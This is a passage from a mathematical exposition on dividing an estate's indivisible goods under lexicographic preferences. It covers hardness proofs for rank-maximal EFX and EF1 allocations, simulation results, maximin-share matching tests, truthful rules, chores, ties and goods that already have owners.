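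EFX rules out nearly all of them, because every envied agent must hold exactly one good. If d+ got both T and B, d− would have nothing and would envy an agent with two goods, so each dummy agent must get one of them. The agent with T has its favourite and envies nobody. The agent with B envies the agent with T, which EFX allows because that agent has only one good. It also envies the literal agent who holds the signature good it ranks second. So if d+ has B, x+ can hold only S+, and if d− has B, x− can hold only S−. The literal agents all have their favourites and envy nobody.

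So for each variable, only one of the two literal agents can receive clause goods. We can treat X as true if d+ gets T and false if d− gets it.

Suppose some choice of truth values makes the formula true. For each variable, the dummy agent that matches its truth value gets T and the other gets B. Each clause has at least one true literal, and the clause good goes to the agent for one such literal. The dummy agent paired with that literal agent has T and does not envy it, so the literal agent can hold more than one good. The allocation is therefore rank-maximal and EFX.

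Conversely, suppose a rank-maximal and EFX allocation exists, and let the T goods determine the truth values. Each clause's good belongs to one of its literal agents, who also holds a signature good. This agent has at least two goods, so under EFX nobody can envy it. The dummy agent paired with it must therefore have T, which makes the literal true and so the clause true.

For example, suppose X is true, so that d+ has T and d− has B. Agent d− envies x−, which EFX allows as long as x− has only S−. Agent x+ can take C1 as well as S+, because d+ does not envy x+. If X were false, d+ would have B and would envy x+ for S+. Giving C1 to x+ would then violate EFX, since removing C1 would not end that envy. C1 would have to go to the agent for Y or the agent for Z. If Y and Z were also false, the clause would be false and no agent could take C1.

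Four of the eight truth assignments satisfy this formula, and each gives three EFX allocations. For example, if all three variables are true, any of the three literal agents for C1 can take C1's good, but each of the other clauses has only one true literal. So 12 of the 5,184 rank-maximal allocations are EFX.

The translation is fast, so a fast test for rank-maximal EFX allocations would also be a fast test for these formulas.

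### Why EFk needs its own proof

The weaker requirement of EF1 might make the test easier. The proof for EFX does not rule this out, because the profiles it uses always have an allocation that is rank-maximal and EF1, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. One such allocation gives each dummy agent one dummy good and gives each clause good to any of its three literal agents. A dummy agent with B may envy a literal agent who holds several goods, but removing the signature good from that agent's bundle ends the envy, because the dummy agent ranks B above every clause good.

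Hosseini and colleagues therefore use a different problem, *partition into triangles*, to prove that the test is NP-complete for every fixed k. In this problem, some pairs of points are linked, and the task is to decide whether all the points can be divided into groups of three in which every pair is linked. The problem stays NP-complete even if the points come in three classes of equal size, with links only between classes. For example, a clinic with equal numbers of doctors, nurses and drivers might want to divide them all into teams with one of each, in which every pair is willing to work together.

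With q people of each kind, the construction for EF1 has q *main agents* and 3q *main goods*, one for each person. Every main agent ranks all the doctors' goods first, then the nurses', then the drivers'. For each pair of people who are not linked, the construction adds a group of 3q + 1 dummy agents and 3q + 1 dummy goods. All dummy agents in a group have the same ranking, which puts 3q of the group's dummy goods first, then the unlinked pair's two main goods, then the last dummy good.

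A rank-maximal allocation gives the main goods to the main agents and each group's dummy goods to the dummy agents in that group. Since q main agents share 3q main goods, one of them must get at least three. A dummy agent with nothing would still envy that main agent after one good was removed, so under EF1 every dummy agent must get something. Each group has as many dummy goods as dummy agents, so each dummy agent gets exactly one.

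In each group, the dummy agent who holds the last good prefers both of the unlinked pair's main goods to it. If one main agent held both, the dummy agent would still envy that agent after either good was removed. EF1 therefore requires that all the main goods held by one main agent belong to people who are linked to each other. Two doctors are never linked, nor are two nurses or two drivers, so a main agent can hold at most three main goods. There are three main goods for each main agent, so each gets exactly three, and the people those goods belong to form a team.

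Conversely, if the clinic can form the teams, each main agent can take the goods for one team. No dummy agent then sees two goods it prefers in the same bundle. The same is true of the main agents, because each holds a doctor's good and every other main agent has only one.

For larger k, the construction adds k − 1 *selector goods* for each main agent, and more dummy agents and dummy goods to each group. Each main agent ranks its own selector goods first, so a rank-maximal allocation gives it all of them. The dummy agent that holds its group's last good also ranks every selector good above that good. If a main agent also held an unlinked pair, it would have k + 1 goods that this dummy agent prefers to its own, and EFk would fail.

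These profiles cannot settle the question for EFX. If there are at least two main agents, every person is unlinked with someone in the same class, so some dummy agent envies whoever holds that person's good. EFX would therefore allow each main agent only one main good, but there are three times as many main goods as main agents, so no rank-maximal allocation is EFX, even if the clinic can form all its teams. Every EFX allocation is EFk, so a yes for EFX implies a yes for EFk, but a no for EFX doesn't imply a no for EFk.

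### When there are only a few agents

In both proofs, the number of agents grows with the formula or the set of people. With six people, the team construction uses at least 23 agents and 27 goods for EF1. An estate usually has far fewer heirs, and Hosseini and colleagues show that the test for EF1 is fast with three agents.

If all three agents have different favourites, an envy-free and rank-maximal allocation exists. Suppose instead that a1 and a2 share a favourite and a3 has a different one, which a3 must receive. If a1 gets the shared favourite, only a2 can be envious. The executor should give a2 the best good that rank-maximality allows, since this leaves the fewest goods for a2 to envy. Under EF1, a1 and a3 can then each hold at most one good that a2 ranks above that good. Agent a1 already holds one, the shared favourite, so there can be at most one other, and it must be possible to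 give it to a3. If this fails, the executor tries giving the shared favourite to a2 instead. A similar search works if all three agents have the same favourite.

The same idea gives a polynomial-time test for any fixed number of agents, n. If there are at least as many goods as agents, EF1 gives everyone something, so the test can try every possible choice of the best good each agent receives. Under EF1, each of the other n − 1 agents can hold at most one good that a given agent ranks above its own best good. So at most n(n − 1) goods can cause envy, and the test can try every way of allocating them. The other goods can go to any agent rank-maximality allows. The number of cases is polynomial in the number of goods, but the exponent grows with n, so the method is impractical for large groups. A similar search works for EFX.

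Additive values make the problem hard with only three agents. Haris Aziz and three co-authors proved in *The Constrained Round Robin Algorithm for Fair and Efficient Allocation* (2019) that it is then NP-complete to decide whether an allocation can be both rank-maximal and EF1. Their proof uses Partition again. Suppose we want to know whether some numbers that add up to 20 can be split into two sets that each add up to 10. Create one good for each number and six extra goods, with these values:

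| Agents | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 | e5 | e6 | Number goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 each |
| Bob and Carl | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 50 | the numbers themselves |

Rank-maximality gives e1 to e4 to Alice, and EF1 requires that Bob and Carl get one of e5 and e6 each. Alice's bundle is worth 100 to Bob, or 60 after removing e1. Bob's own extra good is worth 50, so he needs at least 10 from the number goods, and so does Carl. These goods are worth 20 in total, so an EF1 allocation exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums. The argument requires Alice to rank the number goods in the same order as Bob and Carl, although all of them are worthless to her. Otherwise she might rank some of them higher than Bob and Carl do, and rank-maximality would give her those goods.

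The proof depends on balancing sums exactly. *Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Aziz, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies the related problem of combining EF1 with the largest total value. This problem is always easy for two agents, but it is also NP-complete for any fixed number of agents from three upwards. The paper gives a method that is fast for a fixed number of agents if the values are not huge. When the number of agents can grow, the problem is hard even with small values.

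### Settling for a fairly good signature

If no rank-maximal allocation is fair enough, the executor could look for the best signature among the allocations that are fair enough. This is at least as hard as the original test, because the best signature without any fairness requirement is easy to calculate, and comparing the two signatures would show whether a rank-maximal allocation can be fair enough.

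Aziz and his co-authors suggest a faster compromise, *constrained round robin*. Agents take turns picking goods, and an agent may pick a good only if a rank-maximal allocation is still possible afterward. Agents with the fewest goods have priority. In the five-good example, this method gives g1 to a1, g2 and g4 to a2, and g3 and g5 to a3, which is EFX. It always produces a rank-maximal allocation, but it cannot guarantee EF1, since in some profiles no rank-maximal allocation is EF1. In many of their simulations, it produced fairer results than several methods that maximize the product of the agents' values or the worst-off agent's value.

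### How often the requirements are compatible

Hosseini and colleagues also used simulations to see how often rank-maximality conflicts with fairness. They generated rankings for five agents and between 5 and 100 goods using the *Mallows model*, which makes a ranking less likely the more it differs from a reference ranking. Each pair of goods that a ranking puts in the opposite order multiplies its probability by a number φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0, everyone has the reference ranking, and if φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. They drew 1,000 profiles for each number of goods and each of five values of φ. They then used integer linear programming, which solves optimization problems with whole-number choices, to check which combinations of rank-maximality and fairness were possible.

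When all agents rank the goods the same way, rank-maximality does not restrict who gets which good, so the executor can always achieve EFX but never exact envy-freeness.

When all rankings are equally likely, an envy-free and rank-maximal allocation exists exactly when the five agents have different favourites. With m goods, the probability of this is

(1 − 1/m)(1 − 2/m)(1 − 3/m)(1 − 4/m),

which gives the following values:

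| Goods | Chance that all five favourites differ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 50 | 81% |
| 100 | 90% |

These encouraging figures depend on agents having unrelated tastes. In the Mallows model, the chance that an agent's favourite is the jth good in the reference ranking is proportional to φ to the power j − 1. As the number of goods grows, the chance that all five favourites differ therefore levels off at about 20% if φ is 0.75 and about 1% if φ is 0.5. An estate with one valuable house is probably more like these cases than the one in the table.

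When there were few goods, many more profiles had a rank-maximal allocation that was EFX than had one that was exactly envy-free. This gap shrank rapidly as the number of goods grew. The share of profiles with a rank-maximal EFX allocation first fell and then rose. By the time it rose, nearly all of those profiles also had a rank-maximal allocation that was exactly envy-free.

Hosseini and colleagues think this happens because, with many goods, every agent is likely to get at least two in any rank-maximal allocation. EFX does not allow anyone to envy such an agent, so nobody can envy anyone. To test this, they counted the profiles in which envy-freeness was impossible but some rank-maximal allocation left an agent with at most one good. Only these profiles could allow EFX without allowing envy-freeness. When all rankings were equally likely, the share of such profiles fell close to zero as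 the number of goods increased, and it also tended to fall for φ between 0 and 1. They limited the test to 50 goods because the programs took too long with more.

Rank-maximality was compatible with EF1 and with the maximin share more often as the number of goods increased. Extra goods do not cause the same difficulty for these standards, because an envied agent can hold several goods without violating them.

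### What the hardness means for an executor

An ordinary inheritance can still be easy to divide, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Hard profiles need many agents and many goods with ties for the highest rank. Unrelated tastes produce few ties. With five agents and all rankings equally likely, only about 2.5 goods on average are tied, whether there are 20 goods or 100. Rank-maximality determines who gets all the others, so a computer can usually try every way of assigning the tied goods. Similar tastes produce more ties, but with five agents the search over each agent's best good still takes polynomial time.

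The results matter more to someone designing software for groups of any size, such as a program that assigns several courses to each of a university's hundreds of students. Unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, no program can be both fast and correct for all profiles. The designer can accept a program that sometimes runs out of time, or use a method such as constrained round robin that may miss a suitable allocation.

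A negative answer is also harder to justify to the people affected. Anyone with the rankings can check in a few minutes that a given allocation is rank-maximal and EFX, but there may be no short proof that no such allocation exists.

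## Replacing near envy-freeness with the maximin share

Hosseini and colleagues found that the search for a fair rank-maximal allocation becomes fast if the executor gives up EFX and EF1 and requires only that every heir receive at least their maximin share. The executor then no longer has to compare the heirs' bundles with each other.

### What an agent needs to receive

Suppose there are n agents and m ≥ n goods. However an agent divides the goods into n bundles, at least one bundle contains none of its top n − 1 goods. At best, that bundle contains all m − n + 1 other goods, which happens when the agent puts each of its top n − 1 goods in a separate bundle and the rest in the last one. Under lexicographic preferences, this last bundle is the worst of the n, so it is the agent's maximin share.

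An agent therefore gets at least its maximin share exactly when it has one of its top n − 1 goods or all the other goods. One top good is enough because it outweighs all the lower-ranked goods together. With three heirs and ten items, for example, each heir needs one of their two favourites or all eight others.

When there are as many goods as agents, "all of the others" is a single good, so any agent who gets something passes the test. When there are fewer goods than agents, the maximin share is the empty bundle and every allocation passes.

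### Comparison with EFX and EF1

Under lexicographic preferences, every EFX allocation gives all agents their maximin share. Suppose an agent in an EFX allocation has none of its top n − 1 goods and also lacks one of the remaining goods. It envies everyone who holds one of its top n − 1 goods, so each of those agents can hold only one good. The other n − 1 agents must then each hold exactly one of these top goods, so none of them can hold the remaining good that the agent lacks, which is a contradiction.

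With two agents, the two standards are equivalent. An agent without its favourite must have all the other goods to reach its maximin share, so the agent it envies has only one good.

With more agents, the maximin share is weaker. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with four agents and five goods:

- a1 and a2 rank g1, g2, g3, g4, g5
- a3 ranks g4, g1, g2, g3, g5
- a4 ranks g5, g1, g2, g3, g4

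If a1 gets g1 and g2, a2 gets g3, a3 gets g4 and a4 gets g5, then everyone has one of their top three goods. But a2 prefers both of a1's goods to its own, so removing one does not end a2's envy, and the allocation is not even EF1. The envy can be much greater in larger groups. With ten agents, an agent who gets only its ninth choice has its maximin share, even if another agent holds all eight goods it ranks higher.

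EF1 does not guarantee the maximin share either. Suppose all four agents rank the goods g1, g2, g3, g4, g5 from best to worst, and a1 gets g4, a2 gets g1 and g5, a3 gets g2, and a4 gets g3. Removing g1 from a2's bundle leaves only g5, which everyone ranks last, so the allocation is EF1. But a1 does not get its maximin share, because it has none of its top three goods and only one of the other two.

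The maximin share sets a minimum for what each agent gets, while EF1 limits how much better off another agent can be. An heir who mainly wants to avoid getting very little may be content with that minimum, but one who resents a sibling's larger share may not.

### Testing with a matching

To look for a rank-maximal allocation that gives everyone their maximin share, the executor can link each agent to each good in its top n − 1 that no other agent ranks higher. If a matching gives every agent one of its linked goods, the executor hands those out and then gives each remaining good to any agent who ranks it highest. The result is rank-maximal, and every agent has one of its top n − 1 goods.

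An agent who has reached its maximin share keeps it whatever anyone else receives, so allocating the remaining goods can't violate maximin-share fairness. But under EFX, an envied agent cannot take a second good, so the executor has to consider how every good affects envy. The proof that the EFX test is NP-complete relies on this restriction.

Consider three agents and four goods:

| Agent | Ranking |
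|---|---|
| a1 | g1, x, z, y |
| a2 | g1, y, z, x |
| a3 | z, g1, x, y |

A rank-maximal allocation must give x to a1, y to a2 and z to a3, but can give g1 to either a1 or a2. Both rank-maximal allocations give every agent its maximin share, because each agent needs only one of its top two goods, and x, y and z provide this.

Neither allocation is EFX. Whichever of a1 and a2 gets g1 has two goods, and the other envies that agent. Both are EF1, since removing g1 ends the envy. The second good in the envied bundle is the one the envious agent wants least, so EFX seems too strict here, and the maximin share gives a more reasonable answer.

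### When the first matching fails

A suitable allocation may still exist if no matching gives every agent one of its top n − 1 goods. In such an allocation, some agent must receive none of its top n − 1 goods and all the remaining goods.

Rank-maximality allows this only if all agents rank the same m − n + 1 goods at the bottom, in the same order. Everyone must rank this agent's last choice last, because otherwise the good would have to go to someone who ranks it higher. Everyone must then rank the agent's second-to-last choice second to last, because the last place on every list is already taken. The same argument applies in turn to the rest of these goods.

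If the agents' rankings don't agree in this way, no suitable allocation exists and the executor can stop. If they do agree, every agent ranks the same n − 1 goods at the top. These are too few for n agents, so one agent must take all the lower-ranked goods. The executor combines those goods into one bundle, links every agent to it, and looks for a matching again. A suitable allocation exists exactly when this matching covers all the agents.

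For example, if three agents all rank four goods in the order g1, g2, g3, g4, the first matching fails because only g1 and g2 are available for the three agents. In the second matching, one agent takes g1, another takes g2, and the last takes both g3 and g4.

The second matching can fail too. Suppose a1, a2 and a4 rank g1, g2, g3, g4, and a3 ranks g2, g3, g1, g4. Everyone ranks g4 last, so it forms the bottom bundle by itself. But a3 must get both g2 and g3, which leaves only g1 and g4 for the other three agents.

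Hosseini and colleagues remark in their proof that all agents have the same top n − 1 goods whenever the first matching fails. The usual three-agent profile is a counterexample. There, a1 and a2 rank g1, g2, g3, and a3 ranks g2, g3, g1. The matching fails because a1 and a2 have links only to g1, but their top two goods are g1 and g2, while a3's are g2 and g3. The method is still correct, because the argument above derives the shared bottom goods from rank-maximality without using the remark.

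This profile also shows that a suitable allocation may not exist, even though testing for one is fast. Rank-maximality gives g2 and g3 to a3, so either a1 or a2 gets nothing, although the maximin share of each is {g3}. Adding goods doesn't necessarily help. In the previous section's version with k + 2 goods, a3 gets everything except g1, so one of the other two agents still gets nothing.

But the executor can now explain a negative answer. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matchings, if no matching covers all the agents, then some group of agents has links to fewer goods than it has members. In the three-agent profile, a1 and a2 are such a group because they have links to only one good. The executor can point to this group and to the disagreement between a1 and a3 over which good is worst, and the heirs can check both facts.

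The test also works for large groups. Each agent has at most n − 1 links, so 300 agents have at most 89,700 links in total, however many goods there are. A computer can quickly find a matching in a graph of this size, whereas the searches for EFX and EF1 in the previous section become impractical as the number of agents grows.

### The same truthful rules as before

The maximin share makes it easier to test for rank-maximality but does not widen the choice of truthful rules. If a rule must also be truthful, non-bossy, neutral and Pareto optimal, the only options are the same as under EFX, where each agent gets one pick and the last agent gets the leftovers.

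These rules always give everyone their maximin share. When the kth agent picks, only k − 1 goods are gone, so it gets one of its top k goods. For every agent except the last, this is one of its top n − 1 goods. The last agent gets all m − n + 1 remaining goods, which either include one of its top n − 1 goods or are exactly its bottom m − n + 1 goods.

No other rules qualify. A rule with the other four properties must be a quota rule. Suppose everyone submits the same ranking to such a rule. The n agents can't all have one of the top n − 1 goods, so someone must have all the lower-ranked goods. The other n − 1 agents then each need a top good, so each gets exactly one. Since agents with the same ranking pick from the top down, the agent with the lower-ranked goods must be the last to pick.

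This argument requires at least as many goods as agents, a condition that the published theorem omits. With two goods and three agents, everyone's maximin share is the empty bundle, so a rule that lets the first agent take both goods also qualifies under the maximin-share standard. That rule is not EFX, so the two standards allow different rules in this case.

When there are enough goods, requiring Pareto optimality is redundant, even if the rule may discard goods. Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem shows that the other properties still require a quota rule, and the argument above shows that this rule allocates every good. Unlike under EFX, the rule can't discard the leftovers, because the last agent may need them all.

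Hosseini and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Pareto optimality, but the rule they use as an example is not truthful. In their rule, each agent picks one good in a fixed order. The last agent also gets the leftovers if its pick is its nth choice; otherwise, the rule discards them. Suppose there are two agents and three goods, and a1 takes g1. If a2 truthfully reports the ranking g2, g1, g3, it gets only g2. If it instead reports g1, g2, g3, it still picks g2, but g2 is now its reported second choice, so it also gets g3.

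None of the remaining rules is always rank-maximal, since no truthful rule can be when there are three agents or more than two goods. Agents can also gain by lying even when the matching test succeeds. In the earlier two-agent example, a1 gets g3 by falsely ranking it first. Both agents appear to get their favourite good with or without the lie, so the executor has no reason based on the maximin share to reject either allocation.

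### Chores

An estate can include things that nobody wants, such as a car that someone has to pay to scrap. *Fairly Allocating Goods and (Terrible) Chores* (Hosseini, Mammadov and Was, 2023) extends lexicographic preferences to such cases. Each agent ranks the items by importance and says which are goods and which are chores. The agent compares two bundles by the most important item that is in only one of them. It prefers the bundle with that item if the item is a good, and the bundle without it if the item is a chore.

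The maximin share now depends on the agent's most important item. If that item is a chore, whichever bundle contains it will be the worst. The best the agent can do is add all its goods to that bundle and put the other chores elsewhere, so its maximin share is its most important chore together with all its goods.

If an agent's most important item is a good, the agent can put all the chores in that good's bundle, because the good outweighs them. Its maximin share is then the same as if there were no chores. This share is the empty bundle if the agent considers fewer than n items to be goods, and otherwise all its goods except the top n − 1.

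A rank-maximal allocation gives each good to the agent who considers it most important, among those who see it as a good. It gives each item that everyone sees as a chore to an agent who considers it least important.

If all the items are chores, it is still easy to test whether rank-maximality is compatible with the maximin share. Each agent's maximin share is its worst chore alone, so an agent falls short only if it gets that chore and something else. If the agents don't all have the same worst chore, no agent gets its worst chore under rank-maximality, so every agent gets at least its maximin share. If they do, some agent must take that chore and nothing else, which rank-maximality may not allow. Suppose two agents rank three chores from worst to best, one as c, d, e and the other as c, e, d. Under rank-maximality, the first agent gets e and the second gets d, so whoever gets c has two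 chores.

When goods and chores are mixed, the test becomes NP-complete, even if everyone agrees on which items are chores. The proof uses *set cover*, the problem of deciding whether at most a given number of sets from a list can together contain every element. Suppose a town wants to serve all three of its districts by opening at most two clinics. Clinic 1 would serve districts 1 and 2, clinic 2 would serve districts 2 and 3, and clinic 3 would serve only district 3. Opening clinics 1 and 2 would serve all three districts.

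The translation creates ten items:

- a chore for each district: c1, c2 and c3
- a "payment" good for each clinic the town may open: p1 and p2
- a "filler" good for each district: f1, f2 and f3
- one extra good, b, and one extra chore, d

There are eight agents. Each clinic has one, and there is one spare agent for each district, along with a "setter" and a "filler" agent. Their orders of importance are as follows:

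| Agent | Most important item first |
|---|---|
| Setter | b, c1, c2, c3, d, f1, f2, f3, p1, p2 |
| Filler | f1, f2, f3, d, b, c1, c2, c3, p1, p2 |
| Spare | b, d, c1, c2, c3, p1, p2, f1, f2, f3 |
| Clinic 1 | b, d, f1, f2, c3, p1, p2, c1, c2, f3 |

A clinic's agent ranks items by importance in the same order as a spare agent, except that the chore and the filler good for each district the clinic serves are swapped. This makes the chores for those districts less important to the clinic's agent than the payment goods.

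Under rank-maximality, the filler agent gets the filler goods and the setter gets d. Each district's chore goes to the agent of a clinic that serves the district, and the payment goods go to clinic agents or spare agents. The good b can go to anyone except the filler agent.

There are only six goods for eight agents, and every agent's most important item is a good, so everyone's maximin share is the empty bundle. An agent reaches its maximin share if it gets nothing or if the most important item it gets is a good. The setter has d, and b is the only good it ranks above d in importance, so it must get b. The filler goods are also taken, so a clinic's agent can take a chore only if it also gets a payment good. At most two clinic agents can therefore take chores, and their clinics must together serve all three districts.

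Conversely, if two clinics can serve every district, each clinic's agent can take a payment good and the chores for the districts that the clinic will cover. If the town could open only one clinic, there would be only one payment good, and no suitable allocation would exist because no clinic serves all three districts.

The matching method worked for goods because extra goods never hurt anyone. Here, every chore has to go to someone, and one payment good can make up for any number of chores, but only for certain agents. The executor therefore has to consider all the chores when choosing which agents get the payment goods.

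Mixed items cause no such difficulty if Pareto optimality is enough. Hosseini and colleagues show that there is always a Pareto optimal allocation that gives everyone their maximin share, and that a computer can find one quickly. *Fairly Dividing Mixtures of Goods and Chores under Lexicographic Preferences* (2022) shows that EFX, which is more demanding, can always be achieved for chores alone but not always for a mixture. Deciding whether a given mixture has an EFX allocation is NP-complete.

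The result for the maximin share is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose three flatmates each care more about avoiding cleaning the bathroom than about getting or avoiding anything else. The method can assign the first flatmate the bathroom and every good they want. The second gets any other goods they want, and the third gets the remaining goods and all the other chores that nobody wants. The third flatmate still does better than their maximin share, because that share includes cleaning the bathroom. This conclusion is only as plausible as the assumption that one terrible chore outweighs all the others together.

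### Rankings with ties

If agents can rank some goods equally, they may need more than one good to reach their maximin share. Hosseini and colleagues give a formula for the share in this case, based on a method from earlier work. The agent sorts the goods into classes of equal value and deals them out to n bundles, from the best class to the worst, adding each good to a bundle that is currently worst.

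Suppose r bundles are tied for worst when the agent reaches a class of s goods. Each gets ⌊s/r⌋ of them. Any leftover goods go to different bundles among these r, and the bundles that receive one are no longer among the worst. The agent then divides the next class among the bundles still tied for worst. After the last class, the maximin share is the contents of any bundle still tied for worst.

For example, suppose three agents divide seven goods. Agents a1 and a2 put g1, g2 and g3 in their top class and the other four in a second class. Agent a3 puts g1 to g5 in its top class and g6 and g7 in its second. Agents a1 and a2 each have a maximin share of one good from each class. When a3 splits the goods as evenly as possible, two bundles have two top goods each, and the third has one top good and both second-class goods. This third bundle is a3's maximin share.

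With ties, EFX no longer guarantees the maximin share. Suppose a1 gets g1 and g3, a2 gets g2, and a3 gets the other four goods. Agent a2 envies a1, but removing either of a1's goods ends the envy, because a2 likes the remaining one exactly as much as g2. The allocation is EFX, yet a2 has no good from its second class and so falls short of its maximin share. Moving g6 and g7 from a3 to a2 gives a2 its maximin share, and the allocation remains EFX.

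An executor can always achieve EFX, the maximin share and Pareto optimality together. The method described earlier for EFX with ties continues with a group of agents whom no outsider would envy. To guarantee the maximin share, Hosseini and colleagues also let an agent continue until it has more than its maximin share. Haris Aziz, Bo Li, Shiji Xing and Yu Zhou independently found another method with the same guarantees.

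These methods don't ensure rank-maximality. The matching test doesn't carry over directly either, because it gives each agent only one good, while a2 in the example needs two goods from its top class or one from each class.

### Goods that already have owners

A will may leave particular items to particular heirs and let the executor divide the rest. Prakash HV, Igarashi and Vaish (2024) study such cases in *Fair and Efficient Completion of Indivisible Goods*. They define an agent's maximin share as the highest value, by that agent's own valuation, that the worst bundle can have after the unassigned goods are added to everyone's existing bundles.

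Under this definition, it may be impossible to give everyone their maximin share, even without requiring rank-maximality. Suppose a1 already owns f1, a2 already owns f2, and the executor has to divide g1 and g2:

- a1 ranks g1, g2, f1, f2
- a2 ranks f1, f2, g1, g2

Agent a1 would add g2 to its own bundle and g1 to a2's. The worse bundle is then {f1, g2}, so a1 needs at least one of the two unassigned goods. Agent a2 prefers f1 to everything else together, so it would add both goods to its own bundle. Its maximin share is {f2, g1, g2}, so it needs both.

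A computer can still test quickly whether a suitable allocation exists. Prakash HV and colleagues prove that each agent needs either nothing more, a single good that is valuable enough, or all the unassigned goods from some point in its ranking downwards. If a suitable allocation exists, there is one in which at most one agent needs several goods. If two agents each hold such a set of low-ranked goods, each prefers any good in the other's set to everything in its own. They can therefore swap one good each, and each then needs only the good it received.

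The executor can therefore first look for a matching that gives a valuable enough good to every agent who still needs something. If there is none, the executor lets each agent in turn take its set of low-ranked goods and tries to match the others. With n agents, this takes at most n + 1 matchings.

The method also works if every unassigned good must go to an agent who ranks it at least as high as anyone else does. The executor ignores any assignment that breaks this condition. The trade between two agents, which might break it, is never needed, because two agents can't both hold the unassigned good they rank lowest. Suppose a1 holds g, its lowest-ranked unassigned good, and a2 holds h, its own lowest. Then a1 ranks h above g, and a2 ranks h at least as high as a1 does, so a2 ranks h higher than a1 ranks g. By symmetry, a1 ranks g higher than a2 ranks h, which is a contradiction.

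EF1 is much harder to test for in this setting, where some goods already have owners. Deciding whether the executor can reach an EF1 allocation is NP-complete, even under lexicographic preferences and with no efficiency requirement, whereas an EF1 allocation always exists and is easy to find when no goods have owners. Prakash HV and colleagues left open whether there is a fast test for whether the executor can reach an allocation that satisfies both the maximin share and Pareto optimality in this setting.
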